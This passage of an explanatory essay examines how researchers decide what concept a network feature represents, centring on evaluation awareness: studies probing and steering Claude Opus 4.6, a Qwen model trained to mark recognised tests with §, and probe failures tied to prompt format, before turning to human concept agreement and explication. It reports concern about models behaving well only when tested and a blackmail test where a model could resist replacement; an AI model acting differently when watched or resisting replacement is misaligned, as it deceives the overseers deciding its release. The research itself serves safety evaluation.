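Kripke anticipated an appeal to mechanisms and objected that machines break down, so someone still has to say which outputs are errors. For an ordinary calculator, the designer's intentions settle this, but a neural network's developers don't design its method of addition. If a network gets most sums with 40-digit numbers wrong, it might be adding badly, or it might be correctly computing something that differs from addition for long numbers. As in Geiger and colleagues' example of misrepresentation,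 "it adds, with mistakes" may be the better description even if a list of exceptions fits the outputs more closely.

The same is true of "and". A network that passes the three checks on a thousand short sentences might still fail on sentences of 300 words. The researcher can use the rules to decide what to check, but passing a finite number of checks doesn't prove that the network will always follow the rules.

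### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has no agreed rules of meaning. The concept matters in practice because a model that behaved well only in tests could mislead the people who decide whether to release it.

Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in what the model writes while it reasons, but this can miss a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's results for two versions of Claude. When researchers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

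Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used their natural language autoencoder to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations. If at least one description indicated that the model thought it was in a test, they counted the model as aware in that transcript. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to try to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

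Because nobody can observe what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three comparisons in which the belief should have been stronger on one side, and checked whether their measure showed the same difference.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from real programming sessions (4%) counted as aware. The share was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

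Next, they steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and those on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

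Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder can detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. They add that the measure is useful for comparisons but doesn't show how strongly the model believes this. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was even lower than the rate at which the model mentioned a test in writing.

### Artificial prompts and benchmark formats

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside the model differs between tests and real use. But they object that a state representing how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would have differed in the same way.

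This is clearest for the rewritten prompts. The new chemistry question sounded more natural and no longer had lettered options, so a state for artificial prompts, a state for benchmark formats and a belief about being in a test should all have weakened. Comparing tests with real use has the same problem, because tests tend to be more artificial and more rigidly formatted.

The steering looks more specific because one of the two prompts openly mentioned testing, but the difference between two prompts can contain more than one concept. It also isn't surprising that descriptions of an activation mention tests more often after researchers add a direction taken from a statement about testing.

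A direction can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for evaluation awareness in ten small open models, using six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting the same task as ordinary use. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairs of wordings averaged only 0.37. In one comparison of four models, changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between awareness score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. So a direction labeled "evaluation awareness" may largely represent one way of announcing a test.

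Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the format explanation with a probe for Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary users' messages. When a language model rewrote users' messages as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as benchmark questions. Rewriting the messages in a formal style without changing their format had almost no effect.

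Devbunova also trained a probe on tests and users' messages in both formats. It classified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests and still recognised 98.5% of the benchmark questions. But the examples used to train and evaluate it came from the same four collections of text, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. It also classified none of the prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing safety, as tests.

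Using a prompt's origin as the right answer has another problem. If someone rewrites a user's message as a question with four lettered options, a careful reader might reasonably think it came from a test. If the model also represented the prompt as coming from a test, that representation would be false, but the probe could be detecting it correctly.

### A model that marks its tests

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a better standard. They trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in words. The training included about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that does this.

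When the model was told only that it belonged to this family, it used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but on only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench. Also telling it that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, while telling it that the interaction was not an evaluation lowered the MMLU figure to 0.1%. The questions and their format stayed the same, so format cannot explain these changes, even though the first results alone suggest that the symbol means "exam question".

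Telling the model that it was in deployment hardly changed its use of the symbol on MMLU, which remained at 98.3%. One possible explanation, which Donnelly and colleagues point out, is that somebody could also test a model in deployment. The symbol may also depend partly on the word "evaluation", which the invented documents presumably used often. An instruction such as "Nobody will score your answers" would help decide between these explanations.

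Researchers can also use the symbol to check methods for reading activations. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes made from the original model, which had not learned the symbol. At the position where the probes did best, the top probe had an AUROC of 0.794 on real users' conversations and 0.512 on a benchmark designed to study evaluation awareness. Two other methods were also unreliable.

Part of the trouble may be that "evaluation awareness" covers several things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of it across 37 open models and found that only 1 of the 15 correlations between them was significant. For example, when a model was better at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, a probe on its activations was no more accurate at telling them apart. Weak correlations can also come from noisy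 measurements, so this doesn't prove that the measures concern different concepts. But it does mean that a model's success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the others.

### Cases that separate the readings

To find out what the state in Opus 4.6 represents, a researcher needs prompts for which the proposed readings predict different activity. The table lists some possible prompts and each reading's prediction.

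| Prompt | A belief about being in a test | An artificial prompt | A benchmark format | Tests as a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard multiple-choice benchmark question about geography | active | active | active | inactive |
| A student asks for help with a multiple-choice question from an old exam | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| A user starts a role-play about a dragon who runs a bank | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
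| An engineer asks for help designing a test for another model | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |
| A customer asks about a late parcel, and a note says that graders will score the reply | active | inactive | inactive | active |

Each reading predicts a different pattern. The engineer's request matters in practice because both programming sessions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure may therefore sometimes respond to tests as a topic.

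The prompts only test what activates the state. On the inferential view, the researcher should also test what follows from it. Someone who believes they are in a test should expect somebody to judge their answer, whereas someone who only thinks a situation is artificial may conclude that the people in it don't exist, without expecting to be judged. So the researcher could strengthen the state while the model is writing to the customer, then ask the model whether anyone will score the reply and whether the customer is a real person. If only the answer about the customer changes, the state probably has more to do with artificial situations than with tests.

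### How closely people agree

When a concept has no explicit rules to test against, we can compare the network with people instead. The comparison needs a realistic standard, because people disagree about ordinary concepts.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked about 1,800 people to compare animals or politicians, for example by deciding whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer 88% of the time when a question was repeated, but two randomly chosen people agreed only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. From these results and a second experiment, they estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population.

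Agreement among people therefore limits how much agreement we can expect from a network, and the limit depends on the task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compared models with experts at identifying the sense in which a sentence uses a word. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With broad senses, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.805, and their agreement with three recent models was between 0.807 and 0.816. With finer distinctions, the experts' agreement with each other fell to 0.600, and a model's agreement with them was lower, at 0.549.

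*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) examined where people and models draw the boundaries of concepts. It used 138 insurance claims that depended on the meaning of a word or phrase, with answers from more than 1,300 people. In one claim, the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and an artist's bathtub had cracked and leaked paint. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying.

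Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4, released in 2023, came closest to people's answers. With the most favourable cut-off for turning its probabilities into answers, it matched the majority on 83% of the claims, whereas always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. But the models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Purushothama and colleagues asked each question in nine ways, some of them confusing even for people, and only nine of the 2,070 pairs of a model and a claim produced the same verdict every time.

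For a feature, the researcher would compare its activity with the share of people who accept each case. A good match supports the claim that the feature draws the boundary roughly where people do, but the feature may respond to different cues than people do. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), correlations between models' and people's judgments ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude but only from 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Models generally did better on emotions that particular words reveal, so a feature might agree with people about gratitude just by detecting "thanks".

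### Typical examples

Typicality ratings allow a more detailed comparison than yes-or-no judgments about category membership. If people rate robins as more typical birds than chickens, and chickens as more typical than penguins, a feature for birds might be most active on robins and least active on penguins. A match between ratings and activations across hundreds of items supports the claim that the feature's internal structure is similar to that of the human category.

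A gradient from robins to penguins doesn't show that the feature represents birds. Robins would also come first and penguins last if it represented flying animals, so the researcher would need to try a bat to tell the two apart. The order may also come from how often people write about each animal. A gradient also doesn't show that a concept lacks an exact definition. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though both are odd by the same rule.

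*The One-Word Census* (2026) found large differences between the examples of categories that 105 models gave and the first examples that people gave. Models and people had the same most popular answer in only five of the 14 categories with complete human data. The models' answers were also much less varied, with 75% of models giving their group's most popular answer, compared with 34% of people. These figures only measure which example is given first, so a network could have a very human concept of a precious stone and still name a different stone than most people do.

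### Named rivals and expert opinion

Another substitute is a set of contrast cases, such as the prompts about exams and dragons, chosen to separate the label from particular rivals. If a state is inactive on the dragon role-play and on many prompts like it, the researcher can say that it doesn't simply represent artificial prompts. This discriminant evidence doesn't count against rivals that nobody has thought of, such as a state that represents whether a prompt leaves out the user's reasons for asking.

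Experts can sometimes supply the standard that ordinary speakers lack. In 1979, the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge held that the patient had the concept of arthritis all along, but had a false belief about it, because he used the word as part of a community that relies on doctors to decide exactly what it applies to. Hilary Putnam called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour.

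A network's deference to experts is evidence that some of its unusual uses of a word are errors. If the network stops applying "arthritis" to thighs after the doctor corrects it, we can reasonably treat its earlier answer as a mistake about arthritis rather than as evidence of a different concept. But this is evidence about how the whole network uses a word. A feature that is active on pains in the thigh may still represent joint and muscle pain in general, whatever doctors mean by "arthritis".

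Expert opinion is also often unavailable or divided. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites research in which even experts in a field agreed little about what defines its concepts. Researchers also use different definitions of evaluation awareness.

### Stipulating a definition

The remaining option is to write the missing rules. Carnap called this explication: replacing a vague concept with an exact one that is similar enough to use in its place and more useful for stating general laws. His example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because the animals in the narrower group had much more in common.

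Studies of evaluation awareness already stipulate definitions in their instructions to the language models that classify transcripts. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts a remark that something seems like an "artificial scenario" as awareness. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses a single question about whether the model thought it was being evaluated, tested or placed in an artificial scenario. Under these definitions, a state that represents artificial prompts would largely deserve the label "evaluation awareness", and much of Šekrst and Geld's objection would no longer apply.

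*Trilemma* (2026) separates two kinds of awareness in a model's reasoning. It labels the reasoning "frame" if the model only calls its situation a test or a constructed scenario, and "objective" if the model also considers what the scenario is meant to measure or what answer its author wants. This distinction is useful to someone who worries that a model will adjust its behaviour to please its testers, since a model can't do that without some idea of what they want.

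A researcher could go further and define the concept by the inferences it supports. For example, a state might count as representing a test only if it supports the conclusion that somebody will use the answer to judge the model, and does not by itself support the conclusion that the people in the prompt are invented. The researcher would then have a short list of checks, much as for "and". Passing them supports the claim that the feature fits this definition, but doesn't show that it fits what other people mean by "evaluation awareness". Results based on different definitions may not be comparable.

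The researcher also has to choose the definition before seeing the results, so that it can't expand to fit whatever activates the feature.
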